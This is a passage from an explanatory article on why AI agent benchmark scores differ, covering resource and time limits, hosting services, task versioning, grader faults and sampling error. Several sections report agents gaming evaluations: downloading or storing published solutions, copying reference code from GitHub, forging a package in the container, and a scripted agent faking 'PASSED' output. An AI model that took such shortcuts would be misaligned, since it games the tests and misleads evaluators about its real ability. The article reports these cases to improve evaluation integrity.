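The total gain was 6 points (p < 0.01). Most of the runs that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway, so preventing the crashes added few successes. Above 3x, even if every run saved from a crash had succeeded, more than 2 points of the gain would remain. Those points came from agents that could now install large packages or run memory-intensive tests. Moderate headroom therefore mainly prevented spurious failures, while much higher limits let the agent solve tasks it could not solve before.

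The boundary at 3x is uncertain. The extra resources may have had an effect even if the result is within the noise, and 2 points can separate neighbours on a leaderboard. The boundary also applies only to this benchmark. On SWE-bench, Anthropic gave the agent up to five times the baseline memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and the score rose by only 1.54 points. Other Claude models also gained from extra resources, by varying amounts, but Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models. The post doesn't report two models swapping ranks, although bn-fit-modify shows how they could.

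Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the reservation and the hard limit separately, and set the limit so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. Until evaluators document and match their settings, Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points.

### Recording the limits and how software enforces them

Published scores come from computers with very different resources. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, it reserved the recommended resources and capped use at three times that amount. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which presents two coding models, used 32 processors and 48 GB of memory for each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, and 2 processors and 8 GB for tasks on its other benchmarks.

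A full description of the set-up includes how the resource amounts are applied, as well as the amounts themselves. Harbor's *Managing Resources*, the documentation for Terminal-Bench's evaluation harness, lists several ways of applying the same figure. "Limit" sets only a ceiling, "request" sets only a reservation, and "guarantee" sets both. "Ignore" doesn't pass the figure on, and "auto" leaves the choice to the hosting provider. A task file has only one memory figure, so "guarantee" uses it as both the ceiling and the reservation, the arrangement that caused Anthropic's crashes. An evaluator who chooses "guarantee" should first raise the figure above the task's expected peak.

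A benchmark's makers can at least ensure that one correct solution fits within the limits. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues raised tight limits so that the reference solution and the tests had at least 1.5 times what they needed. Another correct solution that needs more than the reference solution could still exceed the limits.

Installed software also affects scores. Buchanan and colleagues cite an audit in which the Chinese company Z.ai made Terminal-Bench 2.0's containers work properly with Claude Code. One fix added a utility whose absence had crashed the scaffold. Z.ai reported that the environment fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Such repairs can favour the scaffold they were made for, so the makers of version 2.1 made no scaffold-specific changes.

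Evaluators also have to give every agent the same network access. Blocking the internet stops an agent from installing packages, but allowing it lets the agent search for published solutions. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes a scaffold called ForgeCode whose agent sometimes downloaded the solution and put it in its own instruction file. The benchmark's team changed the scores of those runs to zero and began requiring trajectories for every successful run, which are needed to tell whether an agent solved the task or copied the answer.

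### Time limits

A time limit can change scores far more than memory does. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found that over half of all failed runs ended in a timeout. The share was 68% with Claude Code and 18% with Gemini CLI, though the two scaffolds also ran different models.

They then gave some of the agents up to 32 times the standard time. GPT-5.4 had scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in Terminus 2 under the standard limits, but the extra time closed that gap. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex had helped these models mainly by making them faster. A crossed comparison with tight time limits therefore partly measures how fast the scaffolds are, and the higher-scoring scaffold may have no advantage when time is plentiful.

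Terminal-Bench's organisers treat a changed time limit as a change to the task. Their *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains why they withdrew the score of OB-1, an agent from OpenBlock Labs that had seemed to take first place. The company had allowed 30 minutes for every task, although most had a limit of 5 minutes. This lengthened the limit for 75 tasks and shortened it for 3. OB-1 regained first place after the company resubmitted it with the correct limits.

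The five-hour limit in *LongHorizon-Harness* is fair for the comparison with the paper's own baseline, which had the same limit. But the paper also compares its results with the official leaderboard, and the limit makes that comparison unfair, even though the paper kept the benchmark's original memory and processor limits.

Even with the same time limit, agents may not be able to do the same amount of work. *Token Arena* (2026) measured 19 services offering the same open-weight model, gpt-oss-120B, and found output speeds from 248 to 2,988 tokens per second. In five minutes of continuous generation, an agent could produce about 74,000 tokens on the slowest service and 896,000 on the fastest. Speed can also change during the day. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates fluctuate with the time of day, probably because of traffic, but has not measured the effect.

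Some software also enforces limits loosely. *GateTruth* (2026), a study of benchmarks for chip design, checks its time and token budgets only between calls, so one long call can exceed them. Scores also depend on how evaluators treat runs that reach the limit. Buchanan and colleagues graded whatever a timed-out agent had left behind, and 11.8% of those runs passed.

### How Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its limits

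Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, applied Anthropic's method to processors, memory and time. The team ran the tasks with ample headroom and then chose settings that did not affect the final scores. Gian Segato, who wrote the Anthropic post, ran the calibration experiments. Every task now has the same eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach.

In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), Justin Bauer, who reviewed tasks for the benchmark, explains that the limits had to rise because agents had failed some tasks in the previous version because the budget was too small, not because they lacked the ability. Reviewers could see this only by examining agents' behaviour across the whole set of tasks.

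Agents still consume different amounts of resources under the new, equal limits. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Sonnet 5 also still hit a separate limit on the number of tokens in one reply, because the team had not enabled a setting that allows replies of up to 128,000 tokens. This may have lowered its score somewhat, but is unlikely to explain most of its deficit, since it solved 12.4% of tasks and Opus 5 solved 53.9%, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* results page.

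Under generous limits, an agent that solves a task in seven hours gets the same credit as one that solves it in ten minutes, so readers need to know how much time, money and how many tokens each agent used, as well as its score. Generous limits are still a good choice for measuring what a model can do.

### Equal time, equal tokens or equal cost

When budgets do restrict agents, evaluators have to decide what to make equal. The three agents in this example are invented and, for simplicity, spend all their time generating tokens.

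| Agent | Tokens per second | Price per million tokens | Solved with 200,000 tokens per task | Solved with 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | $10.00 | 60% | 62% |
| B | 200 | $10.00 | 50% | 70% |
| C | 50 | $2.50 | 45% | 65% |

Each of the following budgets gives agent A exactly 200,000 tokens per task, but a different agent wins each time:

| Budget per task | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
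| 200,000 tokens | 60% | 50% | 45% | A |
| 4,000 seconds | 60% | 70% | 45% | B |
| $2 | 60% | 50% | 65% | C |

The faster agent B generates 800,000 tokens in 4,000 seconds, and $2 buys 800,000 from the cheaper agent C. The budget's size matters as well as its unit, since B also wins if every agent gets 800,000 tokens. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found such reversals among real models answering single questions. The best model changed with the token budget on all three benchmarks, although not every reversal was statistically significant.

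Real agents also differ on all three measures. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) gives these averages for the top four models, all of them running in Terminus 2:

| Model | Score | Cost per test | Tokens per test | Time per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.64% | $0.50 | 270,000 | 6 min 23 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.27% | $1.34 | 292,000 | 4 min 34 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.77% | $1.02 | 342,000 | 6 min 13 s |
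| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | $3.07 | 257,000 | 8 min 20 s |

Opus 5.5 was the cheapest, GPT-6 Astra was the fastest, and Fable 5.1 used the fewest tokens but was the slowest and most expensive.

Time is the natural measure for someone waiting for the result, but it is hard to reproduce because it depends on the service and its traffic. Evaluators also define it in different ways. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* calculates time by dividing the number of output tokens by the model's output speed, which leaves out the time commands take to run.

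Token counts don't depend on traffic, but models split text differently, and evaluators have to decide whether to count text that the model reads repeatedly. Suppose an agent adds 2,000 tokens to its record at each of 100 steps, and the scaffold sends the whole record every time. The final record is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has read 10.1 million. Services usually store, or *cache*, text they have already processed and charge less for reading it again. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives agents 100 million tokens per task and counts cached input in full. The same limit would be a far larger budget if only new text counted.

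Money has the same problem. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, recalculated the costs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard with one price list and the formula

$$C = (I - R - W)\,p_I + R\,p_R + W\,p_W + O\,p_O.$$

Here *I* is the number of input tokens, *R* is the number of those read from the cache, *W* is the number written to it, *O* is the number of output tokens, and each *p* is the matching price. Suppose an agent reads a million input tokens, 900,000 of them from the cache, at $3 per million for new text and $0.30 per million for cached text. The input costs $0.57, but an evaluator who ignores the cache would report $3. The largest discrepancy on the leaderboard was for a run with a published cost of $489.29 and a recalculated cost of $41.76.

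Which budget is fair depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing an agent for a product should give each agent the same amount of money or time, using current prices and the service they plan to use. A researcher comparing models' abilities should set limits that agents rarely reach, or show the score at several budgets, as Buchanan and colleagues do. Their curves show whether an agent has stopped improving or is merely slow.

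### Step limits and reasoning effort

A limit on steps can favor some models over others, as can a limit on tokens, because models divide their work differently. The Terminal-Bench team found that in version 3.0, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 used more tokens and fewer actions than GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. A tight step limit would therefore tend to hurt the GPT models, and a tight token limit would tend to hurt the Claude models. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same in that test, 33.8% and 34.4%, so either limit could have created a gap between them.

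Many models also have a setting for *reasoning effort*, which controls how much they think before acting. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) notes that each model has its own official levels. "High" may therefore mean different amounts of thinking for two companies' models. On the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, most entries use "max", but Opus 5 and Grok 4.7 use "xhigh" and the Gemini models use "high".

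Choosing the highest reasoning effort for every model is simple to explain but doesn't always give the best score. In 21 of 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues, higher effort did not improve accuracy. Evaluators also can't always control the setting. According to Epoch AI's *terminal bench* page, some scaffolds fix the effort or adjust it during a run, and the evaluator can't correct or even inspect it. For each model, the evaluator should at least record the level requested and, where possible, the number of reasoning tokens used.

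### The service that hosts the model

Most evaluators reach models through a company's *API*, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Anyone with suitable hardware can offer an open-weight model this way, so several companies may sell access to the same model. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosting services, averaging four runs each, and also tested GLM-4.6 on the customer-service benchmark tau-bench. Scores differed between services for every model.

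Many differences came from faults in the services. Some services returned empty or unfinished replies, or cut replies off earlier than advertised. Others rejected requests because too many had arrived. Amazon Bedrock, reached through the intermediary OpenRouter, did not receive the requested reasoning effort setting for gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at all three levels. An evaluator who compared the levels through Bedrock this way might have concluded that reasoning effort makes no difference.

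Hosting services served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than an established Qwen model. This is a problem for early leaderboards, which test new models when hosting is least reliable. Epoch AI calls the hosting service the biggest source of variation in evaluation results, but says elsewhere in the same article that the scaffold has the biggest impact. Its experiment doesn't show which matters more, because it didn't vary scaffolds and counted persistent service errors as wrong answers.

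*Token Arena* also found differences in accuracy between the services offering gpt-oss-120B. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, its table lists accuracies from 41.5% to 51.0%, a gap of 9.5 points, although the caption gives 12.5. The paper attributes the gap to faster versions that store the model's parameters less precisely. An evaluator who picked a service for its speed could be testing a slightly worse version of the model.

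The developer's own service is usually the best reference, though Epoch AI notes that evaluators may not trust it with secret test questions. An evaluator using another service can first try to reproduce a known score. The evaluator should use the same service for the whole run. *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark of infrastructure maintenance, excludes routers that can switch to a different model without notice.

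### What the interface passes back to the model

Epoch AI also cites a 23-point gap that the Chinese company MiniMax reported between two interfaces to its M2 model on a version of tau-bench. MiniMax's original post (2025) attributes the gap to whether the model received its earlier reasoning. M2 reasons between actions and performs best when the scaffold returns that reasoning with the next request. OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions interface doesn't support this, so the model continues without it.

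| Benchmark | Earlier reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning dropped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau² | 87 | 64 | 23.0 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

MiniMax has an interest in these figures, because its post recommends its own service. But the mechanism is plausible, and anyone can test it by running the same agent with and without the earlier reasoning. MiniMax also says that Anthropic's interface can carry the reasoning but many applications that use it leave the reasoning out. Recording the interface's name is therefore not enough to show whether the model received its earlier reasoning.

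Keeping earlier reasoning doesn't help every agent. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) deleted all of an agent's earlier reasoning on 80 tasks. The average score rose from 62.7 to 71.8, and token use fell by 63%. Treating every model identically can therefore handicap some, as HELM's standard prompt would have handicapped Claude 3. The evaluator can follow each developer's documented method, or try both keeping and deleting the reasoning on practice tasks before the scored run.

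Interface effects can also be small. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses interface.

### Runs that break

Service errors lower a score directly if the evaluator counts them as failures. Suppose an agent solves a share *p* of tasks when the service works, and errors end a share *e* of its runs regardless of the task. Its score is then

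$$p\,(1 - e).$$

If an agent solves *p* = 70% of tasks when the model service works, and service errors cause *e* = 10% of its runs to fail, it scores 63%. A competitor that solves 66% of tasks on a service without errors would rank higher despite being worse at the tasks.

When Epoch AI tested hosting services, it retried each failed request up to three times and marked the answer wrong if the request still failed. This substantially lowered the scores of services that rejected many requests for GLM-4.6. The rule suited this test because unreliable service is a drawback for customers. For its own benchmark pages, Epoch AI normally makes sure that no errors remain before publishing a score.

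Such errors can be very common in agent runs. Buchanan and colleagues excluded roughly 27% of the runs available to them because of infrastructure errors. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs run faster, scored 768 runs of its eight main agents. It excluded another 345 because of service failures, cancellations and similar errors, and replaced them with continued or new runs. If the 768 scored runs had an average success rate of 50%, counting those 345 as failures would have lowered the rate to 34.5%.

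Discarding broken runs without replacing them causes the opposite error. If each model call has a 0.1% chance of ending the run, a 50-call task loses about 5% of its runs and a 500-call task loses 39%. The remaining runs come disproportionately from short tasks, which are often easier, so the average may be too high. Repeating a broken run until one finishes without breaking restores the balance between tasks, but shorter attempts at each task are still more likely to be counted.

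Evaluators agree less about timeouts. *Accelerate Bench* counts timeouts and memory crashes as the agent's failures. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, excludes timed-out runs and repeats them until one finishes. An agent that finishes half of its runs in time and solves the task in 80% of those would score 40% under the first rule, if unfinished work earns nothing, and 80% under the second. The first rule makes sense when the time limit is part of the task, and the second when timeouts are mostly caused by slow services.

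*Async-RBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that handle several jobs at once, reruns an attempt only if a documented infrastructure fault made it impossible to score, and keeps the settings the same. Agents that exhaust their budget get no second attempt. The evaluators never pick the best of several valid runs or replace missing scores with zeros. Deciding such rules before seeing any results prevents an evaluator from finding infrastructure faults mainly in the runs that went badly.

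Rerunning an agent cannot always make scores comparable. In *RSIBench-Infra* (2026), which asks agents to speed up the training and running of AI models, Anthropic's service stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on 10 of 20 tasks because the requests might have violated its safety policy. Counting those tasks as failures would measure what a customer can get done with Claude. To compare engineering ability, the evaluator should average every model's scores over the 10 tasks that Claude could attempt.

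When only a few tasks are missing, a reader can calculate how much they could change the score. OpenAI ran 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems when testing o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure difficulties. A model that solved 70% of those 477 would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

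## Versioning tasks and graders

Two agents with the same budget and identical computers can still face different tasks, because benchmark makers keep changing tasks after release. Before Terminal-Bench 2.0 came out in November 2025, its makers had people review the tasks, audited them with language models and tried to cheat the tests. Within months there were over 50 open reports of faulty tasks. In May 2026 the team released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks.

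Buchanan and colleagues sorted the faults into three categories, which overlap:

- In 57% of the 28 tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. The Terminal-Bench team gives the example of a database task whose instructions asked for PostgreSQL while the tests expected Spark SQL.
- In 43%, something outside the task had changed, such as a software package or a web page.
- In 29%, the environment was at fault, for instance because it had too little memory.

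Tasks in lm-evaluation-harness have version numbers too, but an MMLU question doesn't stop working when someone updates a Python package. An agent task can.

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores moved by up to 12 points and rankings by up to three places, although the order stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, while the two weakest agents scored lower on the repaired version. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 19 were hard, so the repairs made little difference to agents that rarely solve hard tasks. Because the change differs between agents, adding a fixed number of points to an old score doesn't convert it to the new version.

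More careful review before release would not have caught every flaw. According to *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), some flaws in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, surfaced only once agents were solving nearly all of its tasks. A grader that rejects an unusual correct solution doesn't affect scores until an agent can find that solution.

### Terminal-Bench's numbering rule

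With version 4.0, in August 2026, Terminal-Bench adopted a numbering rule based on what users have to do with their old results:

- A change in the first number means *rerun*. Something that affects the agent during its work has changed, such as the instructions, the tools, the data, the resource limits or the set of tasks.
- A change in the second number means *regrade*. Only the grader has changed.
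- A change in the third number means *reuse*. The old results stand, because the makers have only changed something like the documentation.

Here is the rule applied to three invented changes, each made to a benchmark at version 5.2.1:

| Change | New version | Old results |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions now mention that the report must be a CSV file, which the tests had always required | 6.0.0 | run the agents again |
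| The tests now accept "3.5" as well as "3.50" | 5.3.0 | grade the saved outputs again |
| The makers correct a spelling mistake in the notes for contributors | 5.2.2 | keep |

The first change can affect scores even though the grader is the same and a report in the wrong format still fails. An agent that failed before the change might have saved its report as a CSV file if it had read the new sentence, so its old failure doesn't show what it would do now.

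Version 4.0 got a new first number because it changed the resource limits and the set of tasks. Version 4.1 changed only the second number because it kept the same 66 tasks and updated the graders, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark* page. Version 2.1 came before the 2026 rule and changed instructions and resource limits, so anyone who applies the rule to its number will wrongly assume that regrading version 2.0 results is enough.

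Terminal-Bench puts dependency pinning in the third category, which seems risky. Pinning fixes a package at one version so that later updates can't affect the task. But if an update had already broken the task for a week in June, agents tested that week faced a harder task, and pinning the package afterwards doesn't correct their scores.

Individual tasks also have versions, so users need new runs only for tasks that are new or significantly different. They should repeat the successful runs on those tasks as well as the failed ones. If an agent solves a task half the time and the evaluator repeats only the failed runs, the agent's expected success rate rises to 75% even though the agent has not improved.

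Anyone who publishes a score should give the exact benchmark version and cite that version's leaderboard, as Terminal-Bench recommends. Buchanan and colleagues would also tie each release to *digests*, short codes computed from each task's files. A digest changes whenever a file does, so it can reveal an edit even if somebody forgot to update the version number.

### Grading again or running again

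Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has kept the grader in a separate container from the agent. When a run ends, the software saves the files the agent produced, such as a database snapshot, a compiled program or a mechanical design, and loads them into the grader's container. If the makers later repair the grader, they can regrade the saved files without paying to run the model again.

The agent loop shows which corrections this allows. If a run ends in state $e_n$ and *G* is the grader, the score is

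$$s = G(e_n).$$

A repair to *G* changes only this last calculation. But the instruction *g* is part of the context at every step, so a different instruction could have led to different actions from the start. A different tool could have changed the actions from its first use onward. If either changes, the saved state $e_n$ is the result of a different task.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that failed correct solutions. In one task, every correct solution edited a configuration file that the hidden tests also needed to edit. The old grader tried to apply its edit on top of the agent's and failed. Faults of this kind caused 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 to fail. The repaired grader restores the file before applying its edit, so the same solution now passes.

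The other task asked for a list of the applications on a Mac. The instructions required agents to preserve the names exactly, so the agents wrote "Sample.app", but the correct answer in the tests was "Sample", and every run failed. Once engineers corrected the instructions, all five systems tested solved the task. The old solutions would have failed again if regraded with the same tests, because they still contained the wrong name.

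The team could have changed the tests to accept "Sample.app", which would have made regrading possible. But it had decided never to change hidden tests to match an instruction, because weaker tests change what the benchmark measures. This rule is expensive because every corrected instruction requires new runs. When the tests themselves were at fault, the team usually discarded the task. Before accepting a correction, it also had a second engineer solve the task from the corrected instructions. That engineer had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution.

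Saved answer probabilities from a multiple-choice test are easier to reuse. An evaluator who has saved the log-probability of each option can switch from the plain sum to the sum per byte in seconds. A new prompt also requires a new run, but usually with one short call per question instead of hours of work.

Regrading also fails when the saved output lacks something the new grader needs, as with the DROP replies that stopped at a decimal point. If a new test measures how quickly a server responds, a saved copy of the server's settings may not be enough.

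Saving too much can also cause problems. The original SWE-Bench Pro grader ran in the container that the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could get full marks without touching the source code, by replacing Python with a program that printed "PASSED". They now save only the agent's changes to the code and grade them in a clean container. Some real agents that couldn't download a package had forged one elsewhere in the container. Their solutions passed in the container they had used but failed in the clean one.

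### Removing tasks

Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped eight of the 74 tasks in version 3.0. The team removed two because models refused to do them, two because solutions were public, two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems, and two because they were *saturated*, meaning every latest-generation model solved them five times out of five.

Suppose an agent had solved 60 of the 74 tasks, including six of the eight that the team removed:

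$$\frac{60}{74} = 81.1\% \qquad \frac{60-6}{74-8} = \frac{54}{66} = 81.8\%.$$

The score rises by 0.7 points, although the agent hasn't changed, because it had solved a smaller share of the dropped tasks (75%) than of the whole set. The score would fall to 78.8% if the agent had solved all eight dropped tasks, and rise to 90.9% if it had solved none. Removing tasks can also change a ranking. A second agent that had solved 58 of the 74 tasks, but only three of the dropped ones, would now score 83.3% and overtake the first.

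Something similar may have happened to Claude Sonnet 5. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* leaderboard lists it at 14.6% on version 3.0 and 12.4% on version 4.0, with a margin of 3.1 points. The first score corresponds to about 10.8 tasks. If Sonnet 5 had always solved the two saturated tasks and never any of the other six, dropping all eight would by itself have lowered its score to 13.3%. The remaining 0.9-point difference is well within the margin, so the lower score is not evidence that the other changes made the benchmark harder for this model.

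One way to plot progress over several versions is to recalculate every score on the tasks that all versions share. The invented agent solved 54 of the 66 surviving tasks both before and after the removals, so its line is flat, as it should be. This method requires published results for each task, and it works only if the shared tasks have stayed the same. They changed in version 4.0, when the team also repaired 19 tasks and recalibrated the resource limits. And if makers keep removing tasks that new models can solve, only hard tasks will be left, on which older models may all score close to zero.

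The other way is to run some of the old agents on the new version, if their developers still offer the models. The Terminal-Bench team published scores for six models on both version 2.1 and version 3.0. Claude Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on the older version and by 12.7 on the newer one, and Grok 4.5 fell from second place to fourth. Even with six models in common, no formula reliably converts a version 2.1 score into a version 3.0 score.

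### When answers become public

Publishing a solution online makes a task easier without changing any of its files, so the version number and the digest stay the same. Terminal-Bench gives agents open internet access but tells them not to look for solutions. The team calls this instruction surprisingly effective, though some agents look anyway, and some developers have given their agents the answers. Terminal-Bench removed OB-1 from the version 2.0 leaderboard for storing encrypted solutions in its program. It also removed Pilot because its developer, QuantFlow, had uploaded each task's tests along with the agent, which QuantFlow called an accident. The team decided to have a model check every successful run for such shortcuts.

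Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

Agents differ greatly in how often they take such shortcuts. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) measured the share of each agent's successes on the original SWE-Bench Pro that came without showing the intended skill. It was 24% for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Fable 5, 11% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5's lead over another model on the same version could therefore come mainly from looking up answers. The paper also warns that maintainers can't confirm a repair works just by inspecting it. They have to run agents on the repaired task, because an agent may still be able to reach another copy of an answer they removed.

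Blocking the internet doesn't remove what a model learned in training. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a task whose tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the instructions did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had introduced the parameter around version 4.1. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce a reference solution or details of the problem text for at least some tasks. Only new tasks can fix this, and their scores form a new series.

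### How often graders are wrong

OpenAI's audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because OpenAI's o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description.
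- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One task described a single bug, but its tests also checked the fixes for two others.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% is a share of the 138 audited tasks. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The audit doesn't show how many of the other 362 have faults, such as tests that are too lenient. Brand and Denain (2025) gave a lower estimate earlier, in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* They checked 40 of the tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, and estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole set was invalid.

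A commenter on Hacker News noticed that the audit's figures seemed inconsistent with the best score at the time, which a co-creator of SWE-bench gave as 93.9%. An agent that failed all 82 faulty tasks could score at most 83.6%, so the leading model must have passed at least 51 of them. Some of these tasks may just be very difficult, or the model may have guessed what the tests required. Memorised solutions would also explain the result. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible.

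OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation that July. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, investigators working with AI agents judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, while a separate group of engineers counted 249. Dan and colleagues repaired or dropped 480, but in 223 of those they changed only grading files, for instance to stop scripts from running far more tests than necessary. Excluding those 223 leaves 257, close to the engineers' 249.

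Computer-use benchmarks have the same problem as coding benchmarks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that 15.3% of the failures it audited across five benchmarks were mis-scored. The main problem on WebArena was answer matching that rejected acceptable behaviour. On AssistantBench, it was changes to the internet, including search engines that no longer existed.

### Comparable scores that mean less than they seem to

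Graders also accept work that the people it is meant for would reject. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI agents can do, published a study of 296 AI-written code changes for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Four maintainers of three of the benchmark's software projects reviewed the changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, and decided whether they would merge each one into the project.

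Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted about 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24.2 points below the automated ones on average, and roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some broke other code or failed to fix the bug, while others worked but did not meet the project's quality standards.

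METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may differ for current agents.

METR's results seem to conflict with OpenAI's on one point. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, across 27 tasks, and found valid work for only one task. But OpenAI had deliberately selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are more likely. Also, when a faulty test rejects a solution that is wrong anyway, the score is still correct.

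Two SWE-bench Verified scores are comparable if the agents had the same tasks, grader and conditions. The scores then show which agent passes these tests more often, but not how many bugs either agent could fix to a maintainer's satisfaction. Ranking agents by maintainer satisfaction may give a different order. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, a difference that a score based only on tests can't reveal.

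Making a score more meaningful can make it less comparable. Maintainers' decisions are closer to what matters in a software project, but they varied enough that maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes their projects had once accepted. Repairing a faulty test improves the benchmark, but new scores are no longer comparable with older ones. The repair is worthwhile if the evaluator can regrade or rerun the older agents. Otherwise, the old and new scores should go in separate tables.

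### Simulated users and model-based graders

Some benchmarks include a second language model that plays a customer. In τ²-Bench Telecom, an agent gives technical support to a simulated user, and both have to act to solve the problem. Suppose the evaluator replaces the model that plays the user, and the new one mentions the error message in its first reply instead of its fifth. The agent then has different information from the first exchange, so under Terminal-Bench's rule this is a first-number change and requires new runs. Replaying the old user's replies to a new agent doesn't avoid this, because the agent may ask different questions.

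A model judge runs only at the end, so the evaluator can replace it and regrade the saved work. Terminal-Bench lists adjustments to such a judge among the changes that alter the second version number. The record should include the judge's exact model version, its prompt, its scoring criteria and the evidence it received. When *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* removed screenshots from the evidence in its audit, one model judge changed 12 verdicts and another changed 13. The first then detected 8 wrongly failed runs instead of 14, and the second detected 6 instead of 10.

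Changing the grading criteria can change a score just as easily. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey in which three model judges assess each document. In version 1.1, a document that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, meaning an important claim that the source documents don't support. A version without that check would be an easier test, even for the same document.

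Model judges also make mistakes that only specialists notice. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research, people who read the agents' work found that automatic checks or a reviewing agent had wrongly failed nine of 168 runs.

Companies sometimes withdraw the models that evaluators use as judges. An evaluator who has to switch should regrade every agent's saved work with the new judge, not just the work of newly added agents.

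## How many tasks, runs and scaffolds a comparison needs

Suppose two agents attempt the same version of a benchmark on identical computers, the same grader marks their work, and agent A scores three points more than agent B. Three things could still overturn that lead:

- The benchmark's makers might have chosen other tasks, and B might have done better on those.
- Either agent might get a different score if it attempted the same tasks again.
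- Another scaffold might suit B's model better.

Whether a comparison needs to account for variation between runs, tasks and scaffolds depends on its claim. If the claim is that A solves more of these 500 tasks than B, only random variation between runs matters. If the claim is that A is better at fixing software, the choice of tasks matters too. If the claim is that A's model is better than B's, the scaffold also matters.

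By default, lm-evaluation-harness prints a standard error next to each score to show the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. A standard error is roughly the typical distance between a measured score and the score the evaluator would get with unlimited data. Biderman and colleagues explain that the software estimates it by bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing questions at random from the finished results and measuring how much the average varies. They treat variation between repeated runs on the same questions as a separate kind. Neither kind includes variation from the scaffold, because models answer MMLU questions without one.

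### Error from the choice of tasks

If an agent solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For an agent that solves 60%, this gives:

| Tasks | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9 points | 46% to 74% |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 56% to 64% |

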